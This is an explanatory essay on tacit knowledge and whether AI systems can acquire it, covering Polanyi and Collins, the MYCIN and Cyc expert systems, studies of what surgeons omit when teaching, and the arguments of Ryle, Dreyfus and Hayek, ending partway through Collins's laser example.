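# Tacit knowledge and AI: can everything a risky decision requires be made explicit or learned from data?

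## What tacit knowledge is and how AI systems acquire knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but have not stated, or cannot fully state. Philosophers and sociologists have argued about it since the 1950s. The argument now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because organisations use software to make, or advise on, decisions that experienced staff used to make on their own.

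In an invented case, a man of seventy-four is recovering in hospital from a hip operation. His temperature, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level are normal, and software that reads these figures puts his risk of getting worse within a day at 2%. The nurse who has looked after him since Monday brings his tea and thinks he is not himself today. He thanked her politely, whereas every other morning he has complained about the tea and made her laugh. She calls a doctor, who orders a blood test that nothing on the chart would have prompted, and it shows an early infection.

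The nurse had a fact and a skill that the software lacked. The fact was that the man had stopped joking, which the chart has no box for. It is an example of unrecorded information, meaning facts that bear on the outcome and that a person on the spot may notice, but that never reach the software. The skill, which is the tacit knowledge, was to take the change as a warning and not as the result of a bad night's sleep. A microphone by the bed might have supplied the fact, but the software would still have needed her skill to interpret it. Even software with all of her skill would have missed the warning if it had no record that the joking had stopped.

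### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge, such as a dosage table or a recipe, is stated in words, rules, formulas or data that another person or machine can use. Most writers trace the idea of its opposite, tacit knowledge, to Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy. "We can know more than we can tell," Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966, reissued 2009). His standard example is a familiar face, which we can pick out among a million others without being able to tell how. In an earlier article, *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that people read moods in a face but can name only vaguely the signs they go by. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but the lists are useless to them until they have learned to apply them at the bedside.

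The famous sentence is ambiguous. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical essay, discusses whether "cannot tell" means cannot tell now or cannot tell ever, and whether a person might be able to put each part into words but never the whole at once. The answer matters to anyone who wants to get knowledge into a machine. If the nurse never had occasion to mention the jokes, adding a question to a form would solve the problem.

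In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the British sociologist of science Harry Collins sorted the reasons why knowledge goes unstated into three kinds. A bicycle can illustrate all three.

- Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of how people happen to deal with each other. A woman lends her neighbour the bicycle and does not mention that the back brake is weak, because she stopped noticing it years ago.
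- Somatic tacit knowledge sits in the body. The neighbour can keep his balance and cannot explain how.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by living there. In traffic the neighbour knows when a driver's hesitation means "after you", and in another city he might get this wrong.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins says relational knowledge is "tacit for no deep reason". It goes unsaid because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. He holds that people could in principle spell out somatic knowledge too, since a physicist can write down the mechanics of balance even if no rider uses them. Collective knowledge is the only kind he sees no way to spell out, and he qualifies this with "as far as we can foresee".

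The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, and Collins notes that they look and feel the same to a person who lacks them. Suppose the hospital sends somebody to interview the nurse. She can easily report the jokes about the tea (relational), but she will struggle to describe what she saw in the man's face (somatic). She may never think to mention her sense of how patients and nurses ordinarily banter in that town (collective), without which the missing joke means nothing. The interviewer will have notes on the jokes but no way of telling how much is missing from them.

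More recently, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argued in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* that most such knowledge goes unrecorded because writing it down costs more than it seems to be worth. For example, doctors record the diagnosis but not the hypotheses they rejected, and researchers publish the experiment that worked but not the ones that failed. This is close to Collins's relational kind, and if it accounted for most of the problem, cheaper note-taking would reduce it. The paper also estimates that 5–20% of an organisation's knowledge is documented. That figure deserves less trust than the explanation, because it rests on one earlier work and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the knowledge that nobody has written down.

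### How knowledge gets into an AI system

Collins does not credit machines with any knowledge, because they do not share human social life. Engineers use the word more loosely, to mean whatever a system can draw on to produce an answer. In that sense, AI systems acquire knowledge in three ways.

The oldest way to give an AI system knowledge is for people to write rules. "If the temperature is above 38 °C and the pulse is above 100, call a doctor" is a rule, and a program can apply it to every patient on a ward all night. The expert systems that dominated AI in the 1980s combined large collections of such rules with a program for drawing conclusions from them. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the great merit of these systems was that anyone could inspect and query their reasoning, but getting the rules out of the experts was very difficult. For example, it is hard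 to write a rule for recognizing that a patient is "not himself". A rule that called a doctor whenever a patient made fewer jokes than the day before would raise too many false alarms.

Training on examples removes the need to write a rule. The developer collects past cases, each consisting of an input and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to reproduce (engineers often call it the ground truth). For the ward software, the input is a patient's chart and the label is whether that patient got worse within a day. The model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Given a chart, it outputs a probability *p* that the patient will get worse. The training program then scores the error, commonly as −ln *p* if the patient did get worse and −ln(1 − *p*) if not, so an estimate of 2% scores 0.02 when the patient stays well and 3.9 when the patient gets worse. The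 program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats this over all the cases many times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, stresses that this process discovers the patterns a model ends up using, and that nobody codes them by hand.

The great attraction of learning from labelled examples is that experts don't have to explain their judgments. A radiologist who cannot say why a shadow on a scan worries her can still mark the scan "suspicious", and a model can learn from thousands of her marks. But it can learn only from the inputs and the labels. Suppose the hospital adds the man with the hip operation to its training data. His record is a normal chart with the label "got worse", so training on it very slightly raises the estimated risk for everybody with a normal chart. The model cannot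 learn about the jokes unless something on the chart happens to vary with them. The figure of 2% may even have been correct as an average over all the patients whose charts look like his, but the nurse was judging him in particular.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, begin with the same procedure, but the text itself supplies the labels. In pre-training, the model reads a passage and predicts the next word, and the word that actually came next serves as the label. This continues for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, the model writes answers, and people choose the ones they prefer. Where a result can be checked, as in mathematics and programming, a program grades the answers instead. Training then adjusts the weights to favour answers that score well. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes some of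 its sources in the system card (a technical account of a new model) for Claude Opus 5. Its web crawler collects public pages but not password-protected ones, so it does not collect a hospital ward's private notes. Anthropic also hires workers to choose between answers, and the model's knowledge stops at May 2026. By preferring one answer to another, a worker can pass on a judgement that he could not have put into words.

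The remaining way to give a system knowledge doesn't change its weights. Along with a user's question, the system can receive instructions, documents found by a search, and the results of tools such as a calculator or a database. A hospital might give a language model its own protocol for infections after surgery, which the model never saw in training. This method has the same difficulty as rules, because somebody has to have written the protocol. Professional judgement may contain constraints that no one has voiced, and *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) aims to put experts' unvoiced constraints into words so that AI systems can use them. Tools reduce the difficulty a little, because a system with a camera can take in things nobody wrote down, and one that can send messages could ask the nurse how the patient seems to her.

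Where an AI system stores knowledge determines what people can do with it. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, compare three places: the weights, the context window (the text a model can take in at one time) and an external memory store. People cannot read or cite knowledge in the weights or move it to a different model, and correcting one item tends to disturb others. They can read text in the context window, but models use long inputs unevenly, and the text is lost when the session ends. An external store lasts longer but usually belongs to a single system. A ward sister can fix a wrong line in a protocol in a minute, but she may never discover the same mistake in a model's weights.

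The word "implicit" can mislead because researchers use it in different senses. Gao and colleagues use it for knowledge that exists only inside a model, while Liu and colleagues use it for knowledge that people never wrote down. A dosage table that a model absorbed in training is therefore implicit by the first definition but explicit by the second, because someone wrote it down.

### Knowledge gaps and high stakes

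A knowledge gap is the difference between what a decision needs and what the system deciding or advising has learned or been given. On the ward, the decision to call a doctor needed information about the change in the man's manner and an understanding of what it meant, and the software had neither. The nurse also knows many things about her patients that no decision about infection requires, and software that lacks them does not have a knowledge gap for that reason. A gap can also exist that no human could fill, if the decision depends on a fact that nobody on the ward can see.

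A high-stakes decision is one in which a mistake causes a large loss, is hard to undo, or both. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002), a review of research on how people choose under such conditions, uses a narrower definition that requires both a large possible loss and a high cost of reversing the choice. Its example is a householder by a river deciding whether to buy flood insurance. The broader definition suits the ward better, because the decision to leave the man alone for the morning is easy to reverse at noon, but the delay may already have harmed him by then.

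### Where the positions part

Four positions run through the dispute.

- Experts' knowledge can go down on paper: with enough time and good methods of questioning, people can turn it into rules and instructions for a machine, and what stands in the way is mostly labour and expense.
- Some knowledge cannot: a line of critics that *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) traces from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in 1972 to Collins holds that skill rests on bodily and social practice which neither rules nor training on precedents can capture.
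- Models can learn unwritten knowledge from examples, and *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) adds that they can uncover it in experts' behaviour and help to pass it on to novices.
- Unspoken expertise is often error, a mixture of habit and prejudice that experts mistake for insight, so that a system without it may decide better than one that copies it.

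A person can hold more than one of these positions, for instance by agreeing with the critics about collective knowledge and with the modellers about somatic knowledge. Much of the disagreement depends on questions that evidence can at least partly settle. One is whether the training data contain what the decision needs or only the part that somebody recorded. Another is whether a model can state what it has learned. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a technical sense that comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who denied that neural networks could have it. If Budding is right, asking a model for its reasons may run into the problem Polanyi described with faces, which people recognise without being able to say how. It also matters whether anyone would notice that something was missing, since the chart on the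 ward looked complete, and whether a human supervisor would supply it, which the nurse could do only because she was still bringing the tea. The last question is how much of this changes when a mistake could kill someone.

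## The view that experts' knowledge can be written down

People who believe that experts' knowledge can be written down can point to programs that worked. In the 1970s a group at Stanford University questioned specialists in infectious disease, turned much of what they said into rules, and built MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give. In a blind test it did about as well as the specialists. The hard part was getting the rules from the specialists, and most of the later debate is about how much of an expert's knowledge careful questioning can bring out.

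### From a rule to a prescription

Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes MYCIN's knowledge as a set of if-then rules, eventually about 500 of them. Suppose a laboratory has grown an unknown organism from a patient's blood. To identify it, the program collects every rule whose conclusion concerns an organism's identity. One of these, RULE036, concludes with a strength of 0.6 that the organism is *Bacteroides*, a kind of bacterium common in the gut, if it is gram-negative (it does not keep the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen. The program tries to settle each condition with its other rules and asks the doctor when they fail. Programmers call this backward chaining because the search starts at the conclusion and works back to the facts it needs.

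The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that behaves roughly like a probability but isn't one. MYCIN takes the lowest certainty among the conditions and multiplies it by the rule's certainty factor. If the doctor is certain of the stain and the shape but only 0.8 sure about the oxygen, the conclusion gets a certainty of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Other rules may then raise or lower that number.

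MYCIN uses this conclusion in further rules. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* includes one that gives a ranked list of drugs for *Bacteroides*, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol at 0.99 and erythromycin at 0.57. Another removes clindamycin from the list if the patient has meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A doctor who wondered why the program needed a piece of information could type WHY, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply.

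In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in 1979, Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. They gave a written summary of each case to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged these prescriptions and the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the Stanford specialists, 57.5% for the doctors who had treated the patients, and 30% for the student. MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of eighty, so the test shows that it was as good as the specialists but not that it was better.

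The comparison also tested only part of the job. MYCIN and the Stanford doctors worked from the same summaries, so somebody had already examined the patient and decided what was worth writing down. MYCIN's rules covered the step from the findings to the drug. For the earlier step, from the patient to the findings, it depended on a fixed list of things to ask about (65 in 1975), and Shortliffe called it "a dubious assumption" that the list included everything clinically relevant. MYCIN could have asked whether the man with the hip operation had a fever, and the answer would have been no.

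### Why the rules were hard to get

For every new rule, the specialist stated a piece of medical knowledge in English, and a programmer translated it into LISP, the programming language the group had used to write MYCIN. They then ran the program on a case, saw where it went wrong, and changed a rule or added one. Van Melle reports that the rules' simple format sometimes could not express everything that went into a medical decision, and that experts new to the system had trouble with its backward order of reasoning until they got used to it.

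Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, listed acquiring experts' knowledge among the important problems in building systems that use it. Engineers came to call this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because a program could improve only as fast as someone could question an expert and write down the answers. By the mid-1980s, many people were working on the problem. Gaines, who helped found a series of workshops on the subject in 1986, recalls planning the first for about 40 specialists and receiving about 120 papers.

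Stefik and Conway (1982), in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, pointed out that the usual method of interviewing experts assumes that the knowledge already exists and that some expert can articulate it. Neither assumption strictly held in their work on computer chip design, so more interviewers would not have removed all of the difficulty of writing the knowledge down.

A correct rule can leave out the reason for it. A rule may forbid giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children without recording that the drug stains their growing teeth. A doctor who has no other drug for a dangerously ill child needs to know the reason, because saving the child would matter more than preventing stained teeth. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) argued that rules like MYCIN's left out the models of disease behind them and the strategy for using them, and that writing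 these down too would make a system easier to understand and change. This approach had some support from experts, a few of whom felt that putting their knowledge into rules had clarified their view of the subject and made their decisions more consistent.

### Cyc

The largest attempt to write down more knowledge began in 1984, when the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc to give computers the common sense that everyone, including specialists, takes for granted. Two examples in *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) are that you have to be awake to eat and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Nobody prints such facts, even in children's books, because readers would find them confusing or insulting. In Collins's terms, most of this is relational tacit knowledge, which people leave unsaid although nothing in principle prevents them from stating it, so it ought to be the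 easiest kind to write down.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain how the staff found knowledge that writers leave unstated. They chose pieces of text at random and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader to see what was meant. In a sentence about leading a horse into a barn while its head was still wet, "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. From this, the staff extracted the facts that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads. They then made each fact as general as they could (animals have heads), wrote it in formal logic and checked it by hand.

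Writing general rules saved the staff a lot of work. Cyc would have needed about a hundred million separate rules to distinguish each of the 10,000 most common types of living thing from every other, such as a moose from a mouse. The staff instead wrote one rule, which treats any two groups in the biological classification as distinct unless one lies inside the other. Cyc could also chain assertions together. For example, it could use half a dozen, including that people love their children and that a first step is an achievement, to conclude that a parent watching a daughter's first step is probably smiling, and it could print the whole argument.

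The work did not end. In WIRED's undated interview *CYC-O*, the interviewer reminds Lenat that the estimated number of rules needed had risen from one million to two million and then to four million. Lenat replies that the team had badly underestimated how ambiguous people are, and that another 20 to 40 million items still had to be added over the next decade. By 2023 Cyc held tens of millions of hand-written assertions, which had taken 2,000 person-years of work.

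MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) announced that Cyc was ready for commercial use after 31 years. When Lenat died in 2023, the physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram wrote an admiring obituary that called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", but he admitted he had never managed to use it (Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*). Yuxi Liu is harsher in *Cyc*, putting the cost at 200 million dollars, finding no evidence of general intelligence, and describing the known commercial uses as ordinary expert-system and database work.

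Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) note in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the project still exists. They also observe that computers have become much better at many of the tasks Lenat had in mind, such as translation and understanding speech, and credit much of this to neural networks, software agents and knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts).

Cyc's record counts more against the codifiers' claim that all of common sense can be written down than against their claim that individual items can be. Its staff wrote down tens of millions of items, one at a time, but never reached a point at which they had written enough, and nobody knows how to work out where that point would be. Lenat and Marcus also concede that a language such as English, though powerful, may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

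Chaudhri and colleagues nevertheless want a new public store of curated knowledge, because the knowledge in language models is mostly implicit and comes with no formal guarantees. They give calculating income tax as one example of a suitable use. It is a good example because the rules of tax law were already written down before engineers began to encode them.

### Questioning experts

Most expertise, unlike tax law, is not already written down, so someone has to draw it out of the people who have it. Researchers call this knowledge elicitation, and Militello (2026) looks back on more than thirty years of developing methods for it.

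The simplest method is to interview the expert about how she does her job. She is likely to describe the work in general terms, as it goes when there are no problems. She can instead think aloud while she works, which ties her account to a real case, but she may leave out whatever she does without thinking.

In the critical decision method, an interviewer takes an expert back through a difficult incident she remembers and asks at each stage what she noticed, what she expected to happen and what else she considered doing. The interviewer would ask the nurse what had struck her before she called the doctor, and what would have persuaded her to let the man sleep. Difficult incidents are not typical, however, and *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* describes an alternative in which experts comment on a colleague they have watched or on a scenario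 of a normal day.

Cognitive task analysis combines several of these methods to list the decisions in a task as well as the actions. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* applied it to vertebroplasty, an operation on the spine through a very small opening. The researchers read existing documents, watched ten operations, interviewed five surgeons, four nurses and four anaesthetists, and asked a panel of experts to agree on the results. They identified six main steps, divided into 21 smaller ones for the surgeons, 20 for the nurses and 22 for the anaesthetists.

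### How much experts leave out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, measured how much good teachers leave out. They filmed three surgeons, reputed to be outstanding teachers, as each demonstrated a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera) to a trainee. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards each surgeon described the procedure again from memory and could add anything missing. An interviewer then conducted a cognitive task analysis, going through the film with each surgeon and asking about each decision. The team used these interviews to list 26 essential steps and 16 decision points, and checked how many of them each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

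| | Steps: said what to do | Steps: said how to do it | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The list of decision points includes how hard one can push without causing harm and whether the patient is tolerating the procedure. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to practice, because experts lose conscious access to the steps of a skill as it becomes automatic.

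A later experiment at the same university, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), studied cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to let a patient breathe. Three experts taught the procedure on film. The researchers interviewed three more surgeons and drew up a reference list of 46 steps. While teaching, the experts left out on average 71% of the items of clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, and they explained how to perform only 13% of the actions. In later interviews, they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% once the interviewer began to probe.

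These figures give some support to the view that experts' knowledge can be written down, because the surgeons were able to put much of what they left out into words. In the first study, every item on the lists came from an interview, so a surgeon had been able to state it when asked the right question. But a step that no surgeon mentioned in any interview is not on the lists and was not counted as an omission. The true share of unspoken knowledge may therefore be higher, and this method cannot measure how much higher. Each study also had only three teachers, and in the first a single analyst conducted the interviews.

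Some of what experts do say is wrong. According to *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education*, clinicians who teach recall only about 30% of the decisions they make automatically, and may fill the gaps with faulty assumptions. A plausible but mistaken reason can be harder to notice than an omission, which may leave a visible gap in the instructions. An engineer who turned such a reason into a rule would have no cause to suspect it until the rule failed.

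Eliciting experts' knowledge well also takes a long time. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that capturing one hour of expertise takes 30 to 35 hours of work, and their own analysis took about 30 hours. Later guidance from surgical societies, *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, still recommends a group of typically more than 15 experts and allows three to six months.

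### Two arguments of principle

Figures like these fit the economic argument in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* that most unwritten knowledge is not worth the cost of writing down. Let *C* be that cost, *b* the benefit each time somebody uses the result, and *n* the number of uses. Writing the knowledge down is worthwhile when *n* × *b* is greater than *C*. If a document takes 30 hours to produce and saves a surgeon one hour of teaching per trainee, it breaks even after thirty trainees, and a small hospital may never train that many. Software can make *n* very large, because the same rule can run in a thousand hospitals. On this view, the amount of tacit knowledge depends on prices and the size of the market.

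The argument explains a good deal, including why nobody had listed the decisions in a colonoscopy before. Its weakness is that no observation could count against it, because a defender can always say that a failed attempt at codification would have cost too much to complete. *C* also has to include the cost of giving readers enough background to apply the text, which may be more than the cost of writing it. Where the knowledge changes from year to year, much of *C* recurs.

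Peterson (2026), who trains experts for a living, argues in *Frequently Asked Questions on Expertise* that experts' knowledge must be hard to put into words, because otherwise people could follow a checklist and would not need the experts. But people also need experts where nobody has paid to have the checklist written. And the specialists behind MYCIN were experts by any ordinary standard, although a set of rules came to prescribe as well as they did. To exclude them, one would have to say that knowledge stops being expertise once someone writes it down, which would make Peterson's conclusion true by definition.

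Some philosophers also defend codification, or seem to, by arguing that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. On this account, a surgeon who knows how to get the camera round a bend in the bowel knows a fact, namely that a certain way of moving the camera is a way to get it round the bend. If skills consist of facts, nothing about a skill as such seems to prevent it from being written down.

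The main reply is that the words "a certain way" hide the difficulty. The surgeon may know the way only as "like this", with the instrument in her hands, and a trainee who reads the sentence learns nothing from it until he has felt the same resistance. Philosophers who hold the view can accept this and say that she grasps the fact in a practical manner. They may be right about what a skill is, but that doesn't help an engineer who still has no rules to put into the system. Even with rules, the engineer would face Gilbert Ryle's older objection that applying a rule well itself takes skill.

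### Writing criteria for language models

Codification has returned on a large scale since 2025, because developers of language models now pay experts to write instructions for the models and criteria for grading their answers. One example is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, which covers thousands of conversations about health. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion describes one possible feature of a good or bad answer and carries positive or negative points. A human expert or another model decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

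In an invented example, a woman writes that her father came home yesterday after a hip operation and has stopped making jokes. A doctor might award 8 points for advising her to call a doctor the same day, award 4 for asking about fever or confusion, and deduct 6 for blaming the change on tiredness. An answer that blames tiredness but still advises a same-day call would score 8 − 6 = 2.

A criterion of this kind is much easier to write than a MYCIN rule. The doctor writes it in English, and no programmer has to translate it. She can ask for "appropriate" urgency without defining the word, because the grader can judge what is appropriate in a given case. This removes half of the old bottleneck, the work of turning the expert's sentence into something a machine can use.

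Experts may also find it easier to state their requirements when they have an answer to look at. An expert who would never think to list a requirement can often see that a bad answer has broken it. MYCIN's designers used this fact by asking specialists for new rules when the program made a mistake. Language models may also reduce the time and staff that interviews take. *Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Elicitation in Industry 5.0*, a review of manufacturing research, considers using them to interview factory operators because traditional methods require so much of both.

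But the criteria still come from experts describing their own standards, and the surgeons in the two studies left out much of what they knew even when researchers told them to be thorough. Doctors who write criteria at a desk have no film of themselves to review and may have nobody to question them.

The doctors also write down mainly know-what, which here means their verdicts on finished answers. Their know-how, the practice of reaching and checking a verdict, is included only where someone has turned part of it into a criterion, such as the one about asking for signs of fever. If the woman had also mentioned that her father was holding his cup in the wrong hand, a model that asked about the cup would get no points for the question unless a doctor had written a criterion for it.

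## The view that some knowledge cannot be written down

No doctor had written a criterion about the cup, but any doctor could have. Critics of codification make a stronger claim: some of what skilled people know would remain unwritten however many criteria they wrote. They draw mainly on four arguments, from the philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Hubert Dreyfus, from Polanyi, and from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People often cite these arguments together, but they don't all prove the same thing. Showing that nobody could put a piece of knowledge into words is different from showing that whatever people write will leave something out. Even if written rules are always incomplete, an engineer can do a lot with them.

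### Ryle: a rule needs somebody who can apply it

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) argued against the belief that acting intelligently means considering a rule and then following it.

1. Suppose that every intelligent action requires a person to consult a rule and then apply it.
2. People can apply a rule intelligently or stupidly.
3. Applying a rule well is therefore an intelligent action too, and by step 1 it requires a further rule about how to apply the original one.
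4. The person must also apply the further rule well, which requires another, and so on without end.
5. Nobody could then ever begin to act. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Ryle imagines a good chess player teaching a bad one every maxim he can think of. The bad player memorizes them all and still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position. Hertzberg makes the same point in *Acting Automatically* (2023) with an instruction manual, which is useless to a reader who does not know what a screwdriver is or how to hold one.

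One objection is that people use what they know without consulting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of somebody who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing, without thinking about how doors open. Stanley and Williamson make a similar reply to Ryle. Newer versions of the argument are meant to avoid this objection by relying on the point that a person can do well or badly at choosing the right maxim even when she does not choose it deliberately.

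In a computer the regress stops at the hardware, because a processor adds two numbers without looking up a rule for adding. Similarly, MYCIN's method of chaining rules together was built into the program and was not one of its 500 rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carlotta Pavese has proposed modeling practical knowledge on computer programs, which break a task into parts the system can already carry out. If she is right, how much an expert has to write down depends on what the reader can already do.

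Ryle's argument therefore shows that rules are never enough by themselves, but it does not show that any particular rule is impossible to write. Ryle himself thought that one can always state, at least in principle, why a skilled person tends to succeed. The difficulty for engineers is that a person or machine has to judge whether a rule's conditions hold. MYCIN could apply a rule about rod-shaped organisms because a person had looked down a microscope and typed in the shape. Applying a rule about patients who are "not themselves" likewise requires a person or machine that can recognize such patients.

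### Polanyi: people cannot list what they rely on

Polanyi's argument concerns the person who has the skill, and it explains why she may be unable to describe it.

1. To recognise a face, a person relies on many particulars, such as the set of the eyes and the line of the jaw.
2. While she relies on them, she attends to the whole face and not to the particulars.
3. She generally cannot tell which particulars she is relying on.
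4. If she turns her attention to them, she stops using them in the same way and may lose the whole. A pianist who starts to watch his fingers falters.
5. She therefore cannot give a full account of what she relies on while she is relying on it.

The third step is crucial, and Polanyi's article *Tacit Knowing* applies it to vast areas of knowledge. But the conclusion is about what one person can say at one moment. Polanyi's *The Logic of Tacit Inference* distinguishes clues that people cannot experience in themselves from clues they could observe directly if they tried. An outsider with a camera may be able to measure both kinds. The surgeons who watched films of their own colonoscopies could name many decisions they had left out while teaching.

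Polanyi also discussed the Identikit, a set of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines that a witness combines into a suspect's face for the police. The finished picture is explicit, and any officer can use it. But the witness could make it only because she could tell when the likeness was right, and she could not say how she knew. Polanyi concluded that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. This conclusion is close to Ryle's and leaves open how much knowledge people can write down.

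*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* tries to make a stronger case with a computer memory in which different records sometimes collide at the same address. If the memory tolerates collisions, some routes from record to record rank above others, although the ranking isn't written in any record. Repairing every collision lets a user retrace each step exactly but destroys the ranking. The paper therefore distinguishes tacit knowledge that a new question can bring out from tacit knowledge that disappears when somebody spells it out. Even so, the designers can state the general law that produces the ranking. The memory proves that the second kind of knowledge can exist in a device, but it is no evidence that the nurse recognizes her patient in the same way.

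### Dreyfus: no list settles which facts matter

Dreyfus wrote when most AI programs worked from facts and rules stated in a formal language. His argument is about how such a program could select which facts to use.

1. A program that works from a list of facts has to pick out those that matter in the present situation.
2. Whether a fact matters depends on the rest of the situation. A patient's politeness matters if he has been rude every other morning.
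3. A rule for picking out the relevant facts would have to mention other facts, and the program would need to know when those were relevant.
4. No list of facts and rules can therefore settle by itself what is relevant.
5. Skilled people escape the difficulty because they do not start from a list. Their bodies, needs and experience make some things in a situation stand out from the beginning.

Two technical problems in AI show what Dreyfus had in mind. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the first, the frame problem, in 1969. Suppose a program represents a hospital ward as a list of statements, and a nurse moves a bed to the window. The program has to update the bed's position and also conclude that the patient's name, blood group and operation date are unchanged. In ordinary logic, that conclusion doesn't follow unless someone has stated that moving a bed leaves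 those facts the same. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need to write up to 100,000 statements, nearly all of them specifying that a particular action doesn't change a particular fact.

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every exception to a rule. For example, a nurse will usually come if a patient presses the call button, but not if the battery is flat, if she is helping somebody who has fallen, or if the fire alarm has gone off, and anyone can think of another exception.

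Logicians found good answers to the narrow versions of both problems. A program can assume that a fact stays true unless some action is listed as changing it, and that a rule holds unless there is evidence of an exception. Nobody then has to write the 100,000 statements. But the program must still recognise that moving the bed has put the call button out of the patient's reach, and perhaps nobody listed that as an effect of moving a bed.

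Dreyfus's argument is strong against the hope of a complete list of facts, and Cyc's history fits it well. But it does not identify any fact that people cannot state, since anyone can write down that a call button is out of reach. It also hardly applies where a programmer can decide in advance what is relevant, as in chess or income tax. Its last step needs separate support, because even if people pick out what matters through their bodies and needs, it does not follow that this is the only way. A system that learns from examples does not start from a list of facts either.

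### Hayek: nobody ever gathers the knowledge in one place

Hayek's argument, from 1945, was part of a dispute about whether a central authority could plan an economy.

1. Good decisions depend on the circumstances of a particular time and place, such as a machine that is standing idle this week or a lorry that is going home half empty.
2. Only the people on the spot know these circumstances, and many of the facts are soon out of date.
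3. A central planner would need all of them together, and in time to act.
4. Nobody gathers them, and the statistics that planners do receive leave out the differences between one place and another.
5. The planner will therefore often decide worse than the people on the spot would.

The knowledge Hayek describes is easy to put into words, such as "the lorry is half empty", but it does not reach the person who decides. His argument is therefore mostly about unrecorded information. Phones and sensors have weakened it since 1945, because they can report the position and load of every lorry each minute. It still has some force, because somebody must decide in advance what to measure, and people may prefer to keep what they know to themselves. Georgescu and Narayanamurti, in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, observe that unwritten know-how gives companies and research groups an advantage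 over their competitors, so they have little reason to share it.

Ryle, Dreyfus and Hayek thus show, for three different reasons, that no explicit statement is complete. Polanyi comes closest to showing that a statement is impossible, but his argument applies only to the person using the knowledge, and only while she uses it. None of the four establishes that some knowledge could never be written down by anyone. The best candidate for such knowledge is collective tacit knowledge, one of the three kinds in Collins's theory.

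### Collins and the laser

Collins gives a different answer for each kind of tacit knowledge. For somatic knowledge, he sees the human body as the only obstacle. A machine has time to use the formula for balance while riding a bicycle, but a human cyclist doesn't.

Collins's main example of relational knowledge is the TEA laser, which sends a pulse of high voltage through carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne retell the story in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026). Many early builders worked from circuit diagrams. The capacitor, which stores charge, was heavy and about the size of a car battery, so they naturally stood it on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode. Their lasers did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group tended to copy its arrangement, in which the capacitor hung upside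 down in a metal frame just above the electrode, and their lasers might work.

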